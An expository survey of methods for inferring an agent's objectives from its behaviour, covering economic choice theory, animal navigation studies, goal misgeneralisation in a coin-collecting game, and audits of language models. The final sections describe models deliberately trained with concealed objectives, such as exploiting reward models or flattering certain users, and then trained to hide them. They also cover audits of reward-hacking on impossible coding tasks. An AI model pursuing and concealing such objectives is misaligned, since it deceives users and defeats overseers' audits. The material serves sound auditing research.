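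More recent studies mostly model particular limitations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people pay attention to, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the agent's policy stays fixed, so early mistakes need not be interpreted as preferences.

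*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for individual answers when a language model learns from people's judgements. It does this because giving less weight to every answer to a misleading question would also discount the answers of people who weren't misled. A lower β makes a biased answer count for less, but the observer still can't tell from it what the person would have said without the bias.

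Kim and colleagues keep every reward function under which each agent falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount, so they don't need to model the mistakes. They point out that methods that maximise the fit to behaviour tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is a mistake. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy stays wrong by a fixed amount, even with a separate β for each agent, while their own method can get arbitrarily close to the right set of rewards. No agent needs to be nearly perfect, as long as the agents' behaviour and the stated limits together rule out the wrong rewards.

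The limits on how far the agent falls short still have to come from outside the observed behaviour. The person who ate two doughnuts worth 6 each and one café meal worth 10 averaged 7.3, which is 27 per cent below the best possible. An observer who assumes that the person falls at most 10 per cent short will rule out the true reward function. An observer who allows 50 per cent will keep it, but will also keep reward functions under which the person prefers doughnuts.

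## Are inconsistent choices a sign of several objectives or of error?

A café customer picks apple cake over a brownie on Monday, a brownie over carrot cake on Tuesday, and carrot cake over apple cake on Wednesday. No single preference order fits all three choices. If the customer ranks them apple, brownie, carrot, then Wednesday's choice was a mistake. But the customer may have a second order, carrot, apple, brownie, and have followed it on Wednesday, in which case none of the choices was a mistake.

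Anyone who wants to predict the customer's choices or help the customer needs to know whether Wednesday's choice was a slip or came from a second preference. If it was a slip, the customer will probably go back to apple cake and would have been glad if the waiter had brought it on Wednesday. If the customer has two preferences, the carrot cake was the right choice, and the customer will want it again whenever the second preference is active. We also can't tell from the three choices which one was the mistake, because ranking the cakes brownie, carrot, apple leaves only Monday's choice unexplained instead of Wednesday's.

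### Counting preference orders

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, measure inconsistency by the smallest number of preference orders that accounts for every choice. An order accounts for a choice if it ranks the chosen option above everything else on offer. In one of their examples, a diner takes chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frogs' legs. Two orders are enough to account for these choices, and the diner has a sensible reason to switch between them, because a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a good steak.

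A person with two aims may still choose according to a single ranking. Suppose a shopper buys the most ethical coffee if it meets a certain ethical standard, and otherwise buys the cheapest. A single ranking describes these choices, with the coffees that meet the standard first, ordered by ethics, and the rest after them, ordered by price. Now suppose the shopper instead buys the most ethical coffee unless it costs more than £10, and in that case buys the cheapest. Offered a fairly ethical coffee at £8 and a less ethical one at £4, the shopper buys the £8 one. If the shop adds an even more ethical coffee at £12, the shopper switches to the £4 one, and it takes two rankings to explain both choices.

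Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 orders are always enough for N options:

1. Pick any option b that the agent does not choose when everything is on offer.
2. For each of the other N − 1 options, write down an order with that option first and b second.
3. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the order with that option at the top explains it.
4. If the agent chooses b, the menu must lack some option x. The order that begins with x and then b explains the choice, because b is the best option available.

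They also prove that almost every possible pattern of choice needs all N − 1 orders when N is large. A small count is informative because arbitrary behaviour would hardly ever produce one. However, this assumes the observer sees a choice from every possible menu. If the café only offers two cakes at a time, an order and its reverse will explain anything the customer does.

An agent whose choices take many orders to explain doesn't necessarily have many motives, because the agent may be following one simple rule. If someone politely takes the second-largest of N slices of cake, explaining their choices takes log₂ N orders, rounded up, so three for 8 slices and ten for 1,000. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale takes more than 40 orders for 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the number of orders is a crude measure,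 and that an explanation is also more convincing when it is easy to say which order applies to which choices.

### Charging for each extra preference

Their count treats every choice as deliberate. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, objects that a few random errors can inflate it badly. Someone with a single preference who occasionally slips may need many orders for a perfect fit, although one order explains nearly everything. Liang instead chooses the number of preferences, k, that minimises

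k + λ × (number of choices that the best set of k orders leaves unexplained)

An extra preference lowers this total only if it explains more than 1/λ choices that would otherwise count as errors. When λ is above 1, minimizing the total leaves no errors and gives Kalai and colleagues' count, the smallest number of preferences that explains every choice. When λ is close to zero, minimizing it gives a single preference and treats every choice that preference can't explain as an error, as an older method by Houtman and Maks does with all inconsistent data.

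Suppose the café offers each pair of cakes 100 times, and we add a second preference only if it explains more than 20 additional choices. A customer who ranks the cakes apple, brownie, carrot and slips 5 times with each pair leaves only 15 choices unexplained, so a second preference isn't worth adding. Another customer chooses apple over brownie and brownie over carrot just as often, but takes carrot over apple 95 times in 100. The best single ranking now leaves 105 choices unexplained, and a second preference would explain well over 20 of them. Either customer could have made the three choices at the start.

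Liang applied the method to Crawford and Pendakur's data on one month of milk purchases by each of 500 Danish households. The extra preferences here belong to different households rather than to one household with several objectives, but the calculation is the same.

| Preferences | Households unexplained | Households the last preference added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
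| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

Crawford and Pendakur reported that five preferences explain all the purchases in their data. If about 5 per cent of purchases are errors, a preference should count only if it explains the purchases of at least 25 households. Three of the five meet that threshold, and Liang thinks the other two are better understood as noise. An analyst who expected 15 per cent of purchases to be errors would keep only two preferences, and keeping all five would be right only if the error rate were below 1.6 per cent. The method therefore replaces a question about the number of preferences with one about the error rate, which is easier to argue about.

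Liang proves that, as the number of choices grows, the method finds the true number of preferences, K, with a probability that approaches 1. The condition is that the share of choices an extra preference must explain lies between two limits:

p ≤ required share ≤ d × (1 − p)^K

Here p is the highest chance of an error in any choice, and d is the number of separate clashes between the preferences in an error-free record, divided by the number of choices. For two preferences, a clash is a pair of choices in which the agent took different options although both were available each time. The value of d can't exceed 1/K.

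If two preferences clash as often as possible, d is 0.5. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the upper limit is then 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405, so any required share from 10 to 40 per cent works. If d is only 0.1, the upper limit falls to 0.081, which is below the lower limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any required share. A low d occurs when one of the preferences is rarely active, or when the menus mostly contain options on which the preferences agree. With more preferences, the error rate must also be lower. With five, it can't be much above 10 per cent even in the best case.

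Knowing how many preferences an agent has doesn't reveal what they are. Suppose a customer sometimes ranks the options apple, brownie, carrot and sometimes ranks them brownie, apple, carrot. An observer could replace the second ranking with brownie, carrot, apple and still explain every choice that the true pair explains. Liang proves that no record of choices, however long, can uniquely identify a set of three or more rankings. It can identify a set of two only if the first choice in each ranking is the last choice in the other.

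An observer who knows the context of each choice, such as whether the customer has had lunch, can infer the preferences exactly from enough data, provided that each context always activates the same preference and errors are rare. Context also helps to separate preferences from errors. If the customer chooses carrot cake only after missing lunch, the choice probably isn't an error.

### Several objectives behind every choice

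The models so far assume that a single preference controls each choice, but several objectives may influence every choice together. Without limits on how the objectives combine, a model of this kind can fit too many patterns of choice. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen study a broad class of these models and show that, under one further assumption, at most five "reasons" are generally enough to account for each "mistake". Useful methods therefore fix in advance how the objectives combine.

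Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, assume that objectives are ranked. The agent compares options on the most important objective and considers the next one only if the difference is too small to matter. This can produce the café customer's cycle without any mistake or change of mind. Suppose the objectives are health and taste, in that order, and differences of less than 1 count as ties:

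| | Health | Taste |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −0.6 | 2 |
| Brownie | 0 | 0 |
| Carrot | 0.6 | −2 |

The numbers are from Hüyük and colleagues; the cakes are only an illustration. Apple and brownie are nearly tied on health, so the agent chooses apple for its taste. It chooses brownie over carrot for the same reason. But carrot is 1.2 healthier than apple, so the agent chooses carrot over apple for health. A single reward function with the same threshold could not produce this cycle, because if apple beat brownie by more than 1 and brownie beat carrot by more than 1, apple would beat carrot by more than 2. The second customer at the café, who reliably took carrot over apple, might therefore have one fixed way of choosing rather than alternate between two preferences.

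Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep patients' average white blood cell count above a safe level, and their second was to shrink the tumour. After learning from 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment, a model with two ranked rewards predicted 92.4 per cent of new comparisons correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for a model with a single reward. The gain was modest even though the simulated experts really did have ranked objectives.

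On real data, the two models differed more in what they implied. Hüyük and colleagues fitted both to about 2.5 million comparisons from liver allocation in the United States in 2019. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how much longer the patient would live with one). The single reward function was

0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

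with both measured in days. It implies that 160 extra days of benefit outweigh 100 days of greater need, and that enough benefit can outweigh any need at all. In the ranked model, no benefit can make up for a difference in need of more than 65 days. This fits the actual system better. Hospitals receive offers of livers according to how sick their patients are, and doctors consider the benefit only when they decide whether to accept. A hospital manager who relied on the single reward function would expect some very sick patients to lose out when they would not.

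Fitting a single objective to the data can even reverse their meaning. In *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, Dong and Zeng (2018) consider people who want to keep two quantities low. The possible combinations form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). Half the people care mostly about the first quantity and choose points near (−0.2, 1.2), while the other half care mostly about the second and choose points near (1.2, −0.2).

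An analyst who assumes one shared objective has to treat these differences as noise around a single best choice. The average of the observed choices is (0.375, 0.375), which lies inside the triangle. An interior point is optimal only if the objective is zero everywhere, so the analyst instead uses the closest point on the boundary, (0.5, 0.5). This point is on the side where the two costs add up to 1, the highest total possible. The only objective that makes it optimal is to maximise the sum of the costs, so the analyst concludes that everyone in the example wants high costs, when in fact they all want low ones.

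Dong and Zeng's own method lets people share a set of objectives but weigh them differently, and estimates both the objectives and the spread of weights. Such methods still need a way to decide how much variety to allow. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, warn that assuming too few types of agent produces one distorted reward function, while assuming too many splits one type into several. In their simulation, half the agents liked walking on grass and half liked rocks. A two-type model fit the routes better than a one-type model, and the difference was statistically significant, but the average log-likelihood per route rose only from −203.732 to −203.699, making each route about 3 per cent more probable. An analyst who penalised extra types, as Liang penalises extra preferences, could easily have chosen the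 one-type model.

### Mice in a maze

An animal's objectives can also change during observation. Much of the work on this uses data from an experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 locations, connected to a home cage. Ten were thirsty, and one dead end in their maze had a spout that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not thirsty and had no spout.

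Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, gave the mice a reward function that changes over time:

reward of location s at time t = Σ α_k(t) × u_k(s), summed over the goal maps k

Each goal map u_k gives every location a fixed number, and the weight α_k(t) determines how much that map counts at time t. Ashwood and colleagues assumed that the weights drift slowly, as thirst and tiredness do. Their algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed, until neither changes. It found one map centred on the water and another on home for the thirsty mice, and an exploration map only for the other group.

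Later studies replaced the gradual drift with sudden switches:

| Study | How the mouse's objective changes | Objectives found in thirsty mice |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Weights drift slowly | Water, home |
| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* | Sudden switches that depend only on the current objective | Water, home |
| Ke and colleagues | Sudden switches that also depend on location; rewards can depend on recent history | Water, home, exploration |
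| Sheng and colleagues | Sudden switches that can depend on the whole history | Water, home, exploration |

According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the thirsty mice tended to head straight for the water at first and return to the entrance once they had drunk enough. The paper's model predicted behaviour better than earlier models, which suggested that objectives change in steps. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) presented a model that outperformed those that ignore the animal's history.

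*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) used a small neural network with a memory to estimate which objective a mouse had at each step. The thirsty mice's movements were divided into 238 stretches of 500 steps, and the model was repeatedly tested on stretches it had not learned from. Its average log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the two models gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52 and 48 per cent respectively. The new model also beat two methods that assume a single fixed reward function.

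These scores may overstate how well the model predicts the mouse's moves. The network's input at each step includes the move the mouse made at that step, so unless the researchers withheld it during scoring, the input contained some information about the moves the model was supposed to predict.

The number of objectives is also partly the researchers' choice. The score improved as Sheng and colleagues added objectives, then levelled off at about four. They chose three because the task has two obvious destinations and exploration made a third objective, and because Ke and colleagues had used three. In one of Ashwood and colleagues' simulations, which had two true goal maps, a model with three maps predicted new routes as well as a model with two.

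The studies' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all analysed the same mice. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports water, home and exploration modes as well, but it used an existing algorithm to divide the movements into those three modes before inferring any rewards.

The single-reward models were also at a disadvantage because their reward functions depended only on the mouse's location and action. After drinking, a mouse gets no more water by staying at the spout for the next 90 seconds, so even a mouse that cared only about water would have no reason to stay there all that time. An observer who ignored the delay could mistake its wandering for a second objective. A fairer test would include the time since the last drink in the single-reward model. Until someone runs that test, the scores are good evidence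 that the mice's behaviour depends on their history, but only moderate evidence that they have several objectives.

### One objective with a hidden state

A defender of the single objective can go further than adding a clock. Let z stand for whatever determines which reward function is active, such as thirst or tiredness, and make it part of the state. Then define

R(s, z, a) = r_z(s, a)

This single reward function gives the mouse exactly the rewards that the switching model gave it. Kalai and colleagues note that a single preference order is enough in their model too, if the analyst adds a "state of the world" to the description of the options. In homeostatic reward, one formula makes water valuable to a thirsty animal and food valuable to a hungry one. This is a version of the same approach, with a hidden state that physiologists can measure.

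The rewards are the same, but the behaviour need not be. Sheng and colleagues calculate the policy for each objective as if the mouse would keep that objective for ever. A mouse that maximises R would take its own future switches into account. Suppose a thirsty mouse will want to go home after drinking, and can choose between two spouts:

| | Steps to the spout | Steps from there to home | Total |
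|---|---|---|---|
| Spout A | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Spout B | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If a mouse pursues only water until the switch, it goes to spout A. A mouse with one objective and some foresight goes to spout B, because the extra step now saves seven later. Regular visits to spout B would therefore favour a single objective. Separate objectives would explain regular visits to spout A, but so would a single objective in a mouse that plans only a short way ahead.

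An experimenter could also make home more attractive, for instance by warming the nest. If the mouse compares all its options on a single scale, it should become more willing to give up a drink to return earlier, even while it is still thirsty. If only the desire for water guides the mouse as it seeks a drink, its route to the spout should not change, though it may switch to heading home sooner.

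The hidden state z also needs evidence independent of the choices it explains. If z is just a label for whichever objective fits best at the moment, the single reward function has no more content than the switching model. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent with a frustration counter that rises by one each time it meets a barrier. The agent's chance of giving up its goal and going back is 15 per cent times the counter, up to 90 per cent. Their model's estimates followed the counter closely without access to it, but nobody can look up such a counter in a real animal to check the estimates. If z is instead the amount of water in a mouse's body, an experimenter can measure it, change it by giving the mouse water beforehand, and check whether the mouse switches objectives as predicted.

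Comparing the two groups of mice in the maze doesn't provide this check, because they differed both in thirst and in whether there was a spout. Brain recordings might help. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the rewards it inferred for freely moving mice with their dopamine levels and found a correlation of about 0.3. This gives the inferred rewards some independent support but leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained. Researchers could look for similar signals at the moments when a model infers a switch.

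Some switches may only be stages of one plan. Sheng and colleagues also applied their model to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control and identified four "intentions": approach, grasp, carry and idle. Each has its own reward function, but the operator probably wanted only to move an object to a particular place. To test this, one could put the object there before the operator begins. An operator who wants nothing else will leave it alone, while one who values grasping for its own sake will still pick it up.

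## How well does inference do when the true objective is known?

With a trained artificial agent, researchers can come close to checking an inferred objective against the true one. The people who trained the agent chose a reward function and kept a copy, so a researcher can infer a reward from the agent's behaviour and compare it with the recorded one. No such record exists for a mouse, so nobody can check in this way whether water, home and exploration were really its objectives.

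The training record shows what the trainers rewarded, but the agent may have learned to pursue something else. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, training could produce either. So when an inferred reward differs from the recorded one, the inference may be wrong, or it may be right and the agent did not learn what its trainers intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

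*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstration of this. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. After training on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent finished them competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

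Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an objective other than the one its trainers rewarded. An agent that had lost its skills would also miss coins, but it would die or get stuck on the way.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to whether it is trying to get them. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent heading for the end of a level often hits the coin in passing, and the trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

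No amount of watching the agent in training would have separated the two objectives. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so a reward of 10 for either gives every run the same total and predicts the same behaviour. Bayes' theorem then leaves the odds where they started, after 100,000 levels as after one:

P(coin | runs) / P(end | runs) = P(coin) / P(end)

Even one level with a moved coin provides evidence about whether an agent seeks coins or the end of the level. Suppose an agent that seeks coins would miss 5 per cent of moved coins, while an agent that seeks the end would miss 44.5 per cent, as the baseline agent did. Each missed coin then multiplies the odds that the agent seeks the end by 0.445 / 0.05 = 8.9, so two misses turn even odds into about 79 to 1. Each collected coin multiplies the odds that the agent seeks coins by only 0.95 / 0.555 = 1.7.

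"Reaching the end" could mean heading for the wall or simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. But its critic, a network that had learned to estimate how valuable each situation was, gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Anyone who relied on the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

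The agent became much more likely to go for the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. Varied training helped less in a maze game. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Scattering the cheese around the corner during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until the scattered area was quite large.

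In another of their games, the agent learned to pursue a means as if it were an end. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An observer who saw only the training levels could not have distinguished an agent pursuing keys from one pursuing chests.

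### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and the developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, asked whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover such a reward from the text a model writes. In place of human judges they used a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, meaning how abusive or offensive. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, and then worked backwards:

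1. Collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training.
2. Treat the later, non-toxic answer in each pair as better than the earlier, toxic one.
3. Fit a weighted sum of features, taken from the model's internal representation of the text, so that the better answers score higher. Pairs in the wrong order incur double the penalty.
4. Compare the fitted scores with those of the classifier.

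Joselowitz and colleagues report that the inferred rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Their breakdown of the errors implies lower accuracies. On a test set that was half toxic, the smaller model's inferred reward recognised 99 per cent of the non-toxic comments but only 50 per cent of the toxic ones, an overall accuracy of about 75 per cent. The same calculation gives about 85 per cent for the larger model.

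An inferred reward can also classify comments well without matching the training reward. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with its training reward on only 72 per cent of the test comments. In 14.6 per cent of cases, the inferred reward matched the comment's label when the training reward did not. Those corrections are useful in a toxicity filter, but an accurate reconstruction would have reproduced the training reward's mistakes.

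Part of the difficulty was the familiar ambiguity, since eight of the reward functions the algorithm passed through sorted comments about equally well, though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The method also requires that training visibly changed the model. When the original training had barely changed the 70-million-parameter model, the algorithm inferred a reward function that classed every comment as non-toxic.

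Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the method in *Learning from Failures* by giving extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranked wrongly or barely separated. Their best classifier raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.760 to 0.802. But it was further from the true reward than two older methods, although they describe it as more faithful. With differences of scale and zero point removed, its distance was 0.822, compared with 0.686 and 0.709 for the older methods. A version that used the true labels to find its errors came closer, at 0.628, but its F1 score was only 0.757.

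Another way to test an inferred reward is to train a new model on it. When Patel and colleagues did this, about 6 per cent of the new model's outputs were toxic, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained on a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent for one trained on the true reward. This test is demanding because training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything in the original data.

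In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used Bayesian inference to estimate a range of plausible rewards, adding the data in five rounds. With models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher than the untrained model's 75 and 77 per cent of the time for toxicity, and about 73 per cent of the time for helpfulness. But inference from the first round alone went wrong, and a model trained on that reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by having almost no content. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

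Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a narrower range of plausible rewards. The extra data probably did help, but a narrow range is weak evidence of accuracy. In a separate comparison, five rounds gave a far narrower range than one, but accuracy was nearly the same (75.2 and 76.0 per cent). Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer however the data are divided into rounds, so if both versions used the same data, the narrower range came from the approximation.

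### A concealed objective

These algorithms had the advantage of text from before and after training, generated in response to prompts that researchers had collected to study toxicity, and everyone involved knew which quality to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

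The objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. The researchers had given the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, such as recipes containing chocolate or Spanish answers that mention a colour. They then trained it to hide what it was doing. Someone who noticed chocolate in an unlikely recipe might conclude that the model likes chocolate. To find the objective, an investigator has to connect dozens of such oddities and work out the beliefs behind them.

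*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The study also introduced a way to get around the concealment by making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

Other researchers have since rebuilt the model on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B and used it to compare methods. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the rebuilt model's word probabilities before and after its special training.

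| Evidence | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to 100 general questions | 2 of the 52 behaviours |
| Its answers to the same questions with the add-on | 16 of the 52 |
| Changes in word probabilities | Words related to at least a third of the 52 |

Even with the add-on, the model never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. Nobody had directly trained one of the 16 behaviours it admitted, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits. The choice of text also mattered. *Diff Mining* found the preference for colour words when it ran the comparison on Spanish or multilingual text.

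A plain confession would not have settled the matter either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had given a secret goal, and it answered that it had a hidden objective.

### Finding the situation that gives it away

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour within ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with the most useful tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the investigated model to continue. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had been most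 strictly trained not to confess it, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as staff of different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

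Methods that examine a model's internal activity may also need a situation that brings out the model's objective. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) searched models' internal activity for features that a set of reference models lacked. The feature for a planted objective, such as promoting a brand of mousse cake, ranked first in all six main runs. But the search used prompts known to bring out the objective, and the models did not show it on harmless control prompts.

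The investigator's own expectations can change the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario, a second acts in it, and others score the result from 1 to 10. The audits measured how far the second model would use unintended workarounds to complete impossible programming tasks. Giving the auditor records of how that model had behaved on a similar test raised the average score for one pair of models from 1.7 to 6.1, and a summary of the test alone produced most of the effect. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration instead lowered the score for another pair from 4.8 to 1.3. The models under examination were the same throughout, so a single score is weak evidence of how strongly a model is disposed to cheat.

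### Predicting new behaviour

The three main cases differ in how much the observers had to go on, and in how well they tested their conclusions.

| Case | Behaviour observed | Other information | Test in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | Runs with the coin at the end and elsewhere | Control over the levels; the critic's estimates | "Go right" fitted all 114 encounters with the permeable wall |
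| Toxicity reward | Answers from before and after training | Which quality the trainers had rewarded; internal features of the text | Sorted unseen comments fairly well; sometimes failed when used to train a new model |
| Concealed objective | The model's replies and other text it wrote | In later studies, the model from before its special training | The model admitted to one behaviour that nobody had directly trained |

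The coin game provides the best evidence, because the researchers could build a level in which the remaining explanations predicted different movements. The toxicity studies mostly tested the inferred reward by using it to score new comments or train a new model. They did much less to test whether it described what the original language model was pursuing. A model that had learned to avoid swear words and one that had learned to avoid hostility would write similar answers to most of the prompts in these studies. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask for a polite insult and a friendly message full of swearing, and see which the model avoids.
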